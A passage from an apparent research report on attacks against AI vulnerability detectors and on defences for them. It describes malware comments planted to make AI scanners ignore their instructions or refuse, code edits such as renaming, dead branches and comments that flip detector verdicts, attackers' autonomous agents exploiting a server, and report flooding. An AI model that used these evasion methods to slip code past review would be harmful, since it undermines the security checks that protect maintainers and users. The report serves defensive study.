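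The experiment mainly supports including framing in a threat model, because each patch came with a plausible reason. It also gives some support for including technical evasion, since the flaw depended on code outside the patch. It provides little evidence about trust, because the false names had no reputation. No language model reviewed the patches, but a detector that reads only the changed function would also miss a dangerous use elsewhere.

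The attack on XZ Utils took much longer. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools, and most Linux systems include its library. In late 2021, an account named Jia Tan began contributing useful changes. Other accounts, which many investigators suspect belonged to the same operation, complained about slow progress and pressed the project's overworked maintainer to accept help. By 2023, Jia Tan could merge code and publish releases.

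In February and March 2024, the account released two versions of XZ Utils that contained a backdoor, a hidden way into a computer. On some Linux systems, it would have let anyone with a secret key run commands through the remote login service. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it in late March while investigating why logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux distributions, but few stable ones.

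Jia Tan gained the right to publish releases by patiently building trust, but the attack also involved technical evasion. Jia Tan hid the main malicious code in binary test files and put part of the script that activated it in the release archive but not in the public repository. Jia Tan had also persuaded OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service for open-source projects, to disable, in its tests of XZ, a feature that the backdoor later used. A vulnerability detector that read only the repository's source code would have missed most of this.

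One smaller change, a stray full stop in a build file, was closer to an ordinary vulnerability. It made a check fail every time, which silently disabled a security sandbox in some builds. A detector might have caught it by reading the build file, or by building the program and checking whether the sandbox was on.

More recent attackers have often not spent years contributing useful work first. According to Zscaler, attackers exploited a misconfigured workflow in the TanStack project in May 2026 and published 84 malicious package files within six minutes. In June, someone who had taken over a Red Hat engineer's account published 96 versions of 32 packages within hours. Neither attack required a reviewer's approval. These cases support the sceptics, because even a perfect detector that checked code before it was merged wouldn't have stopped the attackers from publishing.

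### Text written for AI scanners

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a malware sample with text telling AI models to ignore their instructions. The sample looked like a prototype, and the text failed against the models Check Point Research tested. Check Point's *AI Evasion* calls it the first documented case of its kind.

Later that year, Koi Security found a similar message in an npm package that posed as an add-on for a popular code checker. The message claimed that the code was legitimate, and the program never used it. Koi Security's scanner flagged the package because of the message. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the package was uploaded in February 2024 and downloaded 18,988 times. The package was therefore available for a long time, but this doesn't show that the message caused any scanner to miss it.

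In June 2026, attackers tried to make AI scanners refuse to analyze malware. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* describes malicious packages on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. The packages contained a JavaScript file that opened with a long comment, followed by code for stealing passwords and other credentials. The comment included false instructions and material that language models normally refuse to discuss. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, describes this material as text about nuclear and biological weapons. If the model refused to continue after reading the comment, it might never report the malicious code that followed.

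StepSecurity examined packages from the same wave but describes a different aim. It says the text told the model to report the package as clean. The attackers may have tried both approaches, since Socket also found false instructions in the comment. Socket's AI scanner flagged one package from the campaign, but that package didn't include the JavaScript file, so that detection doesn't show that the scanner could resist the comment.

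Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, tested a sample from the same family of worms on several models. Claude refused in every setup. Gemini refused through its API but not in its chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and flagged both the planted text and the malicious code. The refusals came from a separate safety filter, which sometimes blocked the answer after the model had begun to identify the malware.

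This shows that the technique can work on some setups, but not that it ever got a malicious package past a scanner in use. The sample also had other warning signs that tools can detect without a language model, including heavily obfuscated code and a script that ran during installation. Cohen works for JFrog, which sells security software. Vendors can also change their filters at any time.

The technique has since appeared outside software packages. *GuardBreaker*, published on the security company ESET's news site, WeLiveSecurity, reports a similar comment in a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine in 2026. ESET describes it as an attempt to stop an AI scanner from reading the rest of the file. There is no public evidence that it succeeded.

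A vulnerability detector built on a language model could refuse for the same reasons. But the trick is less suited to a pull request than to malware, because a maintainer would probably notice a comment about weapons and reject the change. It might work better in a third-party package that nobody reads. A refusal could then matter more than it does for malware, because a missing range check comes without other warning signs, such as a suspicious installation script or obfuscated code.

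### Cloudflare's test of comments and file size

In March 2026, the internet company Cloudflare found a script on Workers, its service for running customers' code, that contained thousands of lines in several languages telling AI reviewers the code was safe. To test how well such comments worked, Cloudflare (2026) added up to 1,000 of them to each of 100 scripts that it had already confirmed as malicious or abusive, then gave the scripts to seven models. About half of the scripts were for phishing and about a third for proxies and tunnelling, and none was a legitimate program with an accidental vulnerability.

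Twenty comments lowered one model's detection rate from 90% to 67%, and another's from 72% to 67%. The other five models detected at least as many malicious scripts as before. The average detection rate across all seven barely changed, from 68.0% to 67.4%. With 1,000 comments, it rose to 74.6%, probably because so many claims of safety looked suspicious. But the test included no harmless scripts, so we can't tell how often the same comments would cause false alarms.

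File size made a much larger difference:

| File size | Scripts | Detected, no added comments | Detected, 1 comment | Detected, 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

Cloudflare summarises the last row as a fall in detection to 12–18%. The added comments did not cause most of that fall, since the models caught only 17.6% of the largest scripts without them. These scripts usually contained large, legitimate code libraries around the malicious part, and they exceeded every model's input limit, which ranged from 376 KB to 2.8 MB. Cloudflare had to shorten 47 scripts and may have cut malicious code from some of them, so the low rate may partly reflect code that the models never received.

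File size may also explain what Cloudflare calls the "bypass zone". Detection averaged 53.3% when comments made up less than 1% of a file, compared with 67.3% for the original scripts, and Cloudflare takes this as evidence that subtle comments work best. But a few comments make up less than 1% of a file mainly when the file is large, and the models already did badly on those. Among files of similar size, adding 1 or 20 comments never lowered detection by more than about 7 points. Conversely, comments can easily fill more than a quarter of a small file, and the models caught nearly all the small scripts anyway.

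Cloudflare reports 18,400 calls, but testing seven models on 23 versions of each of 100 scripts would take only 16,100. Eight models would take exactly 18,400. The 789 valid answers for the original scripts also exceed the 700 that seven models could give in one run. The averages may therefore include an eighth model that is missing from the results for individual models.

The file-size problem probably carries over to vulnerability detectors, which also can read only a limited amount of input. LineVul's limit of 512 tokens is an extreme example. Most pull requests are far smaller than 3 MB, so the danger is greater when a team scans a package or a whole upstream release. The percentages don't carry over, because finding code that steals passwords is a different task from noticing a missing check.

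### Why a planted flaw might go unnoticed

The lack of a confirmed attack on a vulnerability detector is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Investigators could tell that the XZ backdoor was deliberate because no honest mistake would hide working malicious code in test files. A missing range check in `save_score` would look the same whether or not it was deliberate. Maintainers would fix it, perhaps with a CVE number, and might never ask why the author left it out. To confirm an evasion, investigators would also need to know that a detector had scanned the code and classified it as benign.

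Attackers may also have had little reason to try, because they can use stolen accounts or use AI to find existing flaws. AI review is also recent, and the XZ attacker spent more than two years preparing.

Suppose attackers had slipped 20 flaws past detectors, and each had a 5% chance of becoming publicly known as deliberate. The chance that none would be known is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With 100 such flaws, it would be below 1%. On these invented numbers, the lack of known cases is good evidence that such attacks are uncommon, but it doesn't rule out a few successes.

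## How can a detector be misused?

An attacker can run a vulnerability detector on someone else's software and exploit what it finds. This kind of misuse has a documented case, a break-in at a university in September 2026, unlike planting flaws that slip past a detector. Detectors can also help attackers learn about flaws from public fixes and let anyone send maintainers more reports than they can handle.

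### Why a noisy detector still suits an attacker

A defender has to fix every flaw that matters, but an attacker needs only one that they can reach and exploit. Suppose a program has 100 exploitable flaws and the defender fixes 90. If the attacker's detector has an independent 10% chance of finding each of the remaining ten, it will find at least one with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

This assumes that the two sides' detectors miss different flaws. If both sides use the same model, the ten remaining flaws are ones it tends to miss, and the attacker's chances are much worse. There is some evidence that different searchers find the same flaws. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), says he thinks someone else would probably have found the flaws that Anthropic's scanner reported to the project. Such overlap is a good reason for defenders to scan their own code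 first.

False alarms also waste more of maintainers' time than attackers'. The detector with 15% precision in the earlier example raised 585 alarms, of which 90 were correct. At an hour per alarm, maintainers would need about 15 working weeks to check them all. An attacker can stop at the first exploitable flaw, which would take six or seven checks on average if all 90 are exploitable, or about 60 if only nine are.

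An agent can run those tests on a private copy of the software, where nobody sees the failures. A detector that is too noisy for a merge gate may therefore be good enough for an attacker. The advantage is smaller if the attacker can't get a copy, because repeated tests on a live server may alert its owner.

### A reporter, a university and the Linux kernel

*I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how Greg Otto, a reporter at the security news site CyberScoop with no coding experience, found a vulnerability in six hours using two free language models. He first used one of them to help choose a target that had many users but attracted less scrutiny than an operating system. He settled on WPIDE, a WordPress plugin for editing and running code on a website, with over 40,000 active installations.

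The flaw lets an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into making unwanted changes. CyberScoop calls it critical, and a third party validated it within 24 hours. Otto reported the flaw and attacked nobody, so his experiment is evidence only of what it takes to find a flaw. It is also a single success, and we don't know how many beginners try this and find nothing.

In the university case, Amazon's investigators found an attacker's control panel on the internet with no password. It belonged to Cairn, an open-source framework that coordinates AI agents. *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026) reports that the operator gave the agents a goal and the addresses of servers at East Asian universities, and left them to choose each step. One attempt failed after 148 actions over 16 hours, including an attempt to exploit Log4Shell,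 a well-known flaw from 2021. In another, the agents spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 username and password combinations, also without success.

The agents then tried MONAI Label, an open-source server for labelling medical scans. It didn't check that uploaded files stayed inside its storage folder and required no login by default. According to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026), the agents went from mapping the server's interface to writing files on it in about 11 minutes. They gained full control in a later session. The flaw was a zero-day, meaning attackers used it before the maintainers had a fix.

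Amazon links the attack to China with moderate confidence, but not to any named group or government. It believes the attackers used the same flaw at a second university, but has not confirmed it. Zorz (2026) notes in *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* that Amazon is the fourth security company in about two months to document attacks that used Cairn. These accounts describe agents probing a running server and don't mention source code, so Cairn may not have acted as a detector in the narrow sense.

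OpenAI's run on the Linux kernel in October 2026 was far larger, and its purpose was defensive. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a pipeline that finds flaws, confirms them, writes exploits and generates patches. Some agents choose parts of the kernel that ordinary users can reach and list suspected flaws. Others try to trigger each flaw in an isolated environment and then to exploit it. Human researchers review the results before anyone reports them to the maintainers. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) gives these figures:

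| Result | Number | Share of suspected flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 2,308 | 100% |
| Flaws reproduced by running the code | 1,724 | 75% |
| Working exploits that give an ordinary user full control | 948 | 41% |

The run cost $1,213,430 in model usage, or about $1,280 per exploit. These figures exclude the salaries of the people who built the pipeline and reviewed its output. The run also depended on a model that OpenAI had not yet released, which Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) identifies as GPT-6 Cyber.

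OpenAI's agents found the candidate flaws themselves; "reproduced" does not mean that they started from a list of known flaws. However, Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, reports that people were already publicly discussing a third of the flaws. All 948 exploits require the attacker to have some access to the machine already, so someone attacking from outside would first need another way in, such as the flaw in MONAI Label.

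The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and said that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen.

The university case mostly fits this view, since a required login would probably have kept the agents out of MONAI Label. OpenAI's run fits less well, because its agents used at least ten exploitation techniques that OpenAI believes are new. That happened in a company's own tests, so it doesn't contradict the agency's account of real attacks. But attackers may eventually have models that can do the same.

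### When a fix reveals the flaw

Maintainers often keep a serious flaw secret while they prepare a fix, a practice called an embargo. In open source, the fix itself can reveal the flaw, because anyone can compare the code before and after the change, work out what was wrong, and attack people who haven't updated. For example, a commit that adds a range check to `save_score` reveals the function, the variable and the missing check, even if the commit message is only "tidy up".

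A detector reduces the work of comparing code before and after a fix. This task is easier than ordinary detection because an attacker reading a project's history, unlike a model in the paired tests, already knows which version came first and only has to find out what the change prevents.

The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, which makes embargoes less effective. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports his conclusion that open-source projects need to patch and release faster.

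For MONAI Label, the gap lasted more than a month. Its maintainers merged a fix into the public code on 19 October 2026 and published an advisory about a month later. On 21 November there was still no fixed version to install, and the newest release dated from 2024. Meanwhile, anyone could have learned about the flaw from the fix, while most users could only block access to the server or turn on its login. The flaw is now on a list kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Constantin (2026), in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*, reports that the government has told federal agencies to patch it.

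Some fixes never lead to a warning. The security company Chainguard has collected over 40,000 findings from AI models in more than 500 open-source projects. In The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026), it describes the first 50 or so that it chose to disclose. The projects had already fixed all of them in their current code, sometimes years earlier, but nobody had requested a CVE, so people who still ran old versions had no way of knowing they needed to update.

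Chainguard publishes a patch and an advisory for each of these flaws, which informs attackers as well as users. Publishing seems right, because an attacker with a detector can find the old fix anyway, while most users will never look for it. Chainguard sells products that address this problem, so it has an interest in describing it as urgent. Its unpublished findings are also a risk, because 42% are of high or critical severity and anyone who stole them would have a long list of targets.

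In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) announced that from 26 October people should report low- and medium-severity curl flaws publicly instead of privately. Over 90% of recent submissions fell below high severity. Public reports let more people help, but attackers can read them before a fix exists.

This is probably a reasonable tradeoff for minor flaws, especially if several people's tools are finding the same ones. The main danger is that the reporter or the project underestimates a flaw's severity, or that an attacker combines several minor flaws. For serious flaws, curl still relies on secrecy and speed. It moved its October release up by a few weeks because of one significant flaw, as Stenberg explains in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026).

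### Burying maintainers under reports

At first, curl's trouble with AI was false reports. The slides for Stenberg's talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) include one about a function that didn't exist, with an invented debugging session and a crash that never happened. Such reports cost little to produce, but a maintainer still had to check them. During 2026 the reports became much more accurate and far more numerous:

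| Period | Reports to curl |
|---|---|
| One week in December 2025 | 6, of which 2 were clearly worthless AI output |
| May 2026 | More than 1 a day on average, 4 to 5 times the 2024 rate |
| Several days in October 2026 | About 10 a day |

The first row comes from Stenberg's weekly newsletter of 13 December 2025, the middle row from a post that Willison (2026) quotes in *The pressure*, and the last row from Stenberg's newsletter of 24 October 2026. The October figure describes a bad week, not an average.

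Accurate reports can be a greater burden than false ones. A maintainer has to understand the problem, decide whether it is a security flaw, and check whether someone else has already reported it. According to Stenberg's slides, this takes hours to days per report, and better reports take longer. At three hours each, ten reports a day would occupy nearly four people full-time. Maintainers can't ignore the reports either. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, considers them typically correct, so ignoring them would leave users exposed to real flaws.

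The free OSS Scanner added to this load. On 5 November it sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs in one email. The maintainers' verdicts on the 45, as Stenberg reports them, were:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 (11%) |
| Ordinary bug | 36 (80%) |
| Not a bug | 3 (7%) |
| Completely wrong | 1 (2%) |

By this count, 41 of the 45 findings were real defects, but only five were vulnerabilities. Penetration testers accepted a far larger share of the findings from an early version of the scanner, but those were all of high or critical severity. The scanner rated 44 of the findings in curl low and one medium. The maintainers also know better than outsiders which behaviour their users depend on for security. Sending reports without human review therefore looks harder to justify for minor findings than for serious ones.

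The completely wrong finding had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described. An attacker could send such a report on purpose to get the maintainer to write or merge the flaw, a variation on the University of Minnesota experiment. A tired maintainer with dozens of other reports to check is more likely to accept one.

An attacker who already knows of a serious flaw could delay its repair by reporting many minor ones, though Stenberg doesn't describe the flood as a deliberate attack. Accurate reports would work best because the project couldn't safely dismiss them. Overwork can also help an attacker gain trust, as it did in the XZ Utils case. Besides making minor reports public, curl now limits each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, after a steep rise in changes made with AI.

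Other projects are under similar pressure. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release as AI bug hunters* quotes kernel maintainers who call themselves "completely overwhelmed". Across all software, Google counted 5,045 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. The number it classed as high-risk also rose, from 131 to 350.

### Decoy bugs

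Defenders could also try to waste attackers' time. *Chaff Bugs* (Hu, Hu and Dolan-Gavitt, 2018) proposed adding large numbers of harmless bugs to a program, so that an attacker would probably find a decoy and spend effort trying to exploit it. Some decoys are harmless because they overwrite only memory that the program doesn't use, and others because they restrict the values that an attacker can write. A decoy version of `save_score` would write past the end of the array, but only into space that nothing else reads.

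Hu and colleagues automatically added thousands of decoy bugs to real programs, including the web server nginx. The programs still worked normally, and the tools then available for judging exploitability rated the decoys as exploitable. But a decoy can still crash the program, so the method suits only software that can safely restart after receiving malicious input.

Planting decoy flaws works only if exploit attempts are expensive, and AI has made them cheaper. OpenAI's run cost about $700 for each flaw it reproduced. If every exploitable flaw came with ten decoys, and each decoy also cost about $700 to investigate, the price of a working exploit would rise from about $1,280 to $8,300. That might deter a petty criminal, but a government could easily afford it.

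Decoys would suit open-source projects especially badly. Attackers could look for them in the public history, and honest people's detectors would flag them, adding to the flood of reports. Hu and colleagues also acknowledged that their decoys had recognisable features that attackers could use to filter them out. A company that distributes a program without its source code is more likely to make the method work, as long as the decoys stay harmless.

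### Who should get the strongest detectors?

AI companies have to decide who may use their best models for finding vulnerabilities. The case for restricting access depends on how much those models help people with few skills. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and says that non-experts can use it to find and exploit sophisticated vulnerabilities. The model also found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. If everyone gets such a model on the same day, attackers can start immediately, while defenders still have to write, release and install fixes.

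Restriction has drawbacks too, because companies can easily leave out people who need the model. Stenberg wrote in his April 2026 newsletter that he had been promised access to a restricted model but was still waiting, although curl has billions of installations. Attackers have other options. Otto needed only free models, and the UK agency says attackers are using cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. A restriction protects users only while the models attackers can get remain clearly weaker than the restricted one.

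Anthropic lets selected organisations use its restricted models through a programme called Project Glasswing. Chainguard, a participant, reports that one six-hour run with Mythos confirmed over a dozen flaws in a single open-source project, most of which let an attacker run code without logging in. Other open-source projects can apply for the free scanner, which sends them findings without giving them the model.

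Defenders also use OpenAI's cyber models. Engineers from the security company Trail of Bits used GPT-5.5-Cyber to set up a system that tests software with large numbers of unusual inputs. According to OpenAI's *patch the planet*, this took less than a day instead of the several weeks or more that Trail of Bits would normally expect.

Sending projects findings instead of a model keeps the model away from attackers, but maintainers still have to check the findings and fix the bugs. A Trail of Bits engineer spent a week on curl, presumably with OpenAI's models, and reported 22 issues. Only one had been confirmed as a vulnerability when Stenberg's newsletter of 12 June 2026 appeared. Reports with tested patches would help more, and OpenAI's Linux pipeline produces patches that people review. Even then, the project has to decide whether each patch is right.

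Briefly restricting a detector while giving maintainers early access seems better than releasing it immediately or restricting it for a long time. The length of the head start matters less than what defenders can finish in that time. If it takes a week to find a flaw, two weeks to fix it and two months for most users to update, a one-month head start leaves most users exposed when the model becomes public. Funding maintainers and releasing fixes faster could protect more of those users than restricting the model for another month.

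## How should a detector be tested and defended?

A team should test its detector against an attacker who knows the defences and revises each attempt. In published experiments, retraining a detector or cleaning up its input stopped some attacks but not others. Misleading names and comments cannot affect the evidence from running the code or proving properties of it, but these methods cover only some kinds of flaw.

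### An evaluation in eight steps

1. Write down the threat model, including what the attacker may edit and how many tries they get. Without one, a team may test whichever attack is easiest to download and mistake the result for its own risk.

2. Confirm that an input triggers each flaw both before and after the edit. For `save_score`, this means running both versions with the index 12 under a memory checker. Otherwise an edit that accidentally repairs the flaw counts as a successful attack, and so does a function that was never vulnerable. Checking by hand is slow: Li, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Making Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detectors Robust*, needed about 105 hours for 200 programs. A saved exploit can check every edited version automatically, but it needs a program that runs, and most datasets contain only single functions.

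3. Attack only the flaws that the detector correctly flags, and report clean recall separately. This avoids crediting the attack with flaws that the detector already missed. If the detector's answers vary, repeat the review without an attack too, because some verdicts will change by chance.

4. Make the same edits to benign code, including functions that the detector wrongly flags. An edit may simply make a model flag more code, or less. *LLMxCPG* (2025) tested a detector guided by graphs of the code, and found that behaviour-preserving changes raised its recall on PrimeVul but lowered its precision. Recall alone would have suggested that the edits improved the detector.

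5. Let the attacker adapt. Give them the defended detector and have them search again for edits that work. A defence that stops attacks prepared before it existed may still fail against someone who knows about it.

6. Hold back some kinds of change for the final test. A detector trained on renamed variables may do well on other renamed variables and still fail on a rewritten loop. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* points out that earlier studies used similar kinds of change for training and testing, which hides this problem.

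7. Report the worst case over all attacks, with the number of queries and the cost. Small choices matter here. When Sun and colleagues moved an optimised comment from the start of a function to the end, its success rate against Llama 3.1 8B rose from 42% to 75%. Luck matters too, since three separate searches for new names gave success rates against CodeAstra that varied by about 9 points around an average of 81%.

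8. Test the whole pipeline as well as the model. The model's result alone doesn't give the risk to the project, and some weaknesses lie in the software around the model. In Sun and colleagues' tests, a comment that imitated the format of the detector's answer flipped 55% to 99% of correct detections, depending on the model. Tests limited to renaming or restructuring would never reveal this.

The team has to repeat these tests whenever it changes the model. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) compared how well Llama and Foundation-Sec, a version of Llama fine-tuned for security work, recognise malicious PowerShell scripts. Fine-tuning improved ordinary accuracy but made the model easier to evade. *SoK* (2025) tested six language models and a smaller fine-tuned transformer on vulnerability detection, and found that clean performance did not predict robustness.

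### Training on attacked code

Adversarial training adds edited code with correct labels to the training data, so that the detector learns to ignore the edits. Li, Tang and colleagues found that the ordinary version left many samples close to the boundary between "vulnerable" and "benign", where a small change can flip the verdict. Their method, ZigZag, trains two classifiers that share one set of learned features, and alternates between two steps:

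1. Keep the features fixed. Train both classifiers to label the original code correctly, but to disagree as much as possible on edited samples that either of them gets wrong.
2. Keep the classifiers fixed. Retrain the features until the classifiers agree again.

With ZigZag, an edit has to fool two classifiers with quite different decision boundaries. On a test set of mostly edited programs, the early neural detector SySeVR missed 68% of flaws, compared with 10% on unmodified code. Ordinary adversarial training reduced the miss rate on the edited set to about 32%, and ZigZag reduced it to 19%.

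ZigZag trained its detector on three of eight kinds of edit. The detector missed 18% of flaws under those three and 21% under the five unseen kinds, which is encouraging, but one tool produced all eight, so they may have had features in common. Averaging across edits also understates the risk, because an attacker needs only one that works. Of 19 real flaws that edits had hidden from the original detector, the ZigZag version still missed 12 under at least one kind of edit, even though the attacker in this experiment did not adapt to the new detector.

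A model's original training may also help. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) applied four kinds of restructuring to its test functions. Most models did worse, but UniXcoder held steady, which the study credits to contrastive learning, a method that trains a model to represent matching samples alike. The study used fixed edits, however, and when Rath and colleagues tried many variants of each function, UniXcoder still missed 13% of the vulnerable functions it had originally detected.

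Sun and colleagues ran a harder test in 2026. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on all five of their kinds of edit, then searched for new attacks on the hardened model:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success of comments | 42% | 0.2% |
| Success of inactive blocks | 99% | 0% |
| Success of unused macros | 65% | 17% |
| Success of branches that never run | 87% | 68% |
| Success of renaming | 43% | 90% |
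| Complete resistance | 0.13% | 3.88% |
| Clean recall | 31.0% | 24.7% |

Renaming became twice as effective, although the training data included renamed code. An attacker who knew this would switch to renaming. The hardened model also caught fewer flaws before any attack. It flagged 24.7% of the vulnerable functions, and only 3.88% of those stayed flagged under every attack, or about 1% of all the vulnerable functions. The 2025 survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* warns that adversarial training can fail against new strategies and make a model worse on ordinary code. The drop in recall on ordinary code fits the second warning, and the renaming result suggests that even strategies included in training can remain a problem.

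### Cleaning up the code first

Before the detector reads the code, a team can instead remove the parts an attacker might exploit. When Sun and colleagues stripped out comments and preprocessor lines, attacks that relied on them stopped working completely. Attacks that used renaming or branches that never run were unaffected.

This cleaning changes much ordinary code, since 57% of the functions contained comments and 13% contained preprocessor lines. Depending on the model, the false positive rate fell by up to 6.6 percentage points or rose by up to 1.8. A team should therefore retest its detector on cleaned code, and perhaps retrain it.

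Preprocessor lines can exclude code from one build but include it in another, such as a build for a different operating system. If the cleaning step deletes this code, an attacker can put the flaw there and the detector will never receive it. It is safer to prepare the code separately for each build that the project releases.

Names are harder to clean up because they carry useful information. Replacing every name with a neutral one would defeat optimised names and remove little useful information from `save_score`. But if a variable called `is_admin` becomes `v7`, a missing permission check is much harder to notice. Sun and colleagues tried a milder method, in which they made five copies of each function, randomly renamed up to two identifiers in each, and took a majority vote of the detector's predictions. This lowered the success of renaming attacks by only 2 to 9 points.

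How a team prepares the code can affect robustness as much as the choice of model. *Fool Me If You Can* (2026) tested six models that judge whether two pieces of compiled code are similar, using 9,565 altered versions of 620 programs. Robustness depended heavily on pre-processing and the design of the training pipeline. Vulnerability detectors perform a different task but face a similar problem, because an attacker who knows the pre-processing steps can run them privately and keep only the edits that those steps don't undo, such as restructured loops.

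EP-Shield, which Mu, Xu and colleagues (2025) present in *Evaluate-and-Purify*, looks for suspicious names and repairs them. A language model with 7 billion parameters rates how natural the names in a piece of code look, from 1 to 5. If the score is 2 or lower, it replaces the odd names with ones that fit what the code does, and the detector then reads the repaired version. The table shows how often each defence restored the right verdict after a successful renaming attack:

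| Detector | Familiar attacks, adversarial training | Familiar attacks, EP-Shield | New attack, adversarial training | New attack, EP-Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 92% | 96% | 73% | 99.5% |
| CodeGPT | 88% | 93% | 66% | 97% |
| PLBART | 88% | 87% | 82% | 87% |

EP-Shield performed much better against an attack absent from its training data. It wrongly flagged about 4% of clean samples, which may do little harm if better names leave the verdict unchanged. However, this benchmark was far easier than PrimeVul, since the detectors were already about 99% accurate on it. The test examples for familiar attacks also seem to come from a set that Mu and colleagues had filtered to only the cases GPT-4 could repair, which would inflate the results for those attacks.

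None of the attackers knew about EP-Shield. An attacker who did could rate names with their own language model and discard the odd ones. Some attacks already produce suitable names by accident. Against PLBART, about 10% of one method's successful examples scored 4 or 5. The defence would still limit attackers to plausible names, which should make their work harder, but it doesn't protect against restructured code.

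### Combining models

Two detectors help only if they miss different flaws. Let *m*₁(*x*) and *m*₂(*x*) be the chances that each detector misses flaw *x*, and assume that their remaining random errors are independent. The chance that both miss a randomly chosen flaw is

E[*m*₁*m*₂] = E[*m*₁] E[*m*₂] + Cov(*m*₁, *m*₂).

The covariance is positive when flaws that are hard for one detector tend to be hard for the other. If each misses 20% of flaws, they would miss 4% in common with zero covariance, but 20% if they always missed the same ones.

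In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) applies this formula to a model that writes code and another that checks it, and proposes measuring the ratio of the observed joint failure rate to the rate independence would predict. If the two detectors above miss the same 12% of flaws and independence predicts 4%, the ratio is 3. Buying models from different companies doesn't guarantee a low ratio, because the companies may train them on much of the same public code. Ghanem treats the broader claim, that models which build, defend and test software fail together, as a hypothesis that nobody has measured directly.

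A low average ratio may not help against an attacker who chooses the flaw and the edit. In Sun and colleagues' transfer tests, unused macros worked on both Llama and StarCoder2, while inactive blocks worked on Llama but not on StarCoder2. Using both models might therefore stop inactive blocks, but an attacker facing both would use a macro. Adding models also adds false alarms. If either of two detectors can block a change and each has a 5% false positive rate, up to 10% of benign changes get blocked.

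### Evidence that does not depend on a model's opinion

Other tools can add a different kind of evidence, because they analyse what the program does:

| Evidence | Example for `save_score` | What an adaptive attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| A data-flow path from a static analyser | `i` can travel from the network to the array with no check on the way | Pass the data through code that the analyser can't follow |
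| A crashing input | With the index 12, the memory checker stops the program | Choose a flaw that the tests don't reach or that causes no crash |
| A proof | No input of a given size makes the repaired program write outside the array | Choose a flaw that the proved property doesn't cover |

A language model may suggest the input, but comments in the code don't affect whether the program crashes on it, and anyone who doubts the result can run it again. A crash is therefore strong evidence of a flaw, though failing to find a crash is much weaker evidence of safety.

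Static analysers give weaker evidence because they have to approximate what a program does. In Li, Tang and colleagues' tests, the commercial analyser Checkmarx missed 58.5% of the flaws in the mostly edited programs and wrongly flagged 38.6% of the benign functions. They didn't report its results on unmodified code alone, so it isn't clear how many of these errors the edits caused.

Ghanem reports that systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted synthetic vulnerabilities, at an average cost of about $152 per task, in the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. They also found 18 previously unknown flaws in real code. These results are good, but finding planted flaws in a contest is easier than finding flaws that an author has revised to evade the system.

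Proofs can establish that a certain kind of flaw is absent. In the largest example so far, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a project with the company Theorem, Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, which tests them with small programs that pass in large numbers of unusual inputs but cannot try every input.

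Claude turned these tests into proofs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that the test programs exit normally on every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports their total length as 180 million lines.

A person can trust a model's proof without reading every line. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a proof checker, a small program that is itself verified, rejects any invalid proof, even if the model that wrote it was confused or misled by an attacker. The person only has to check that the proof establishes the intended property.

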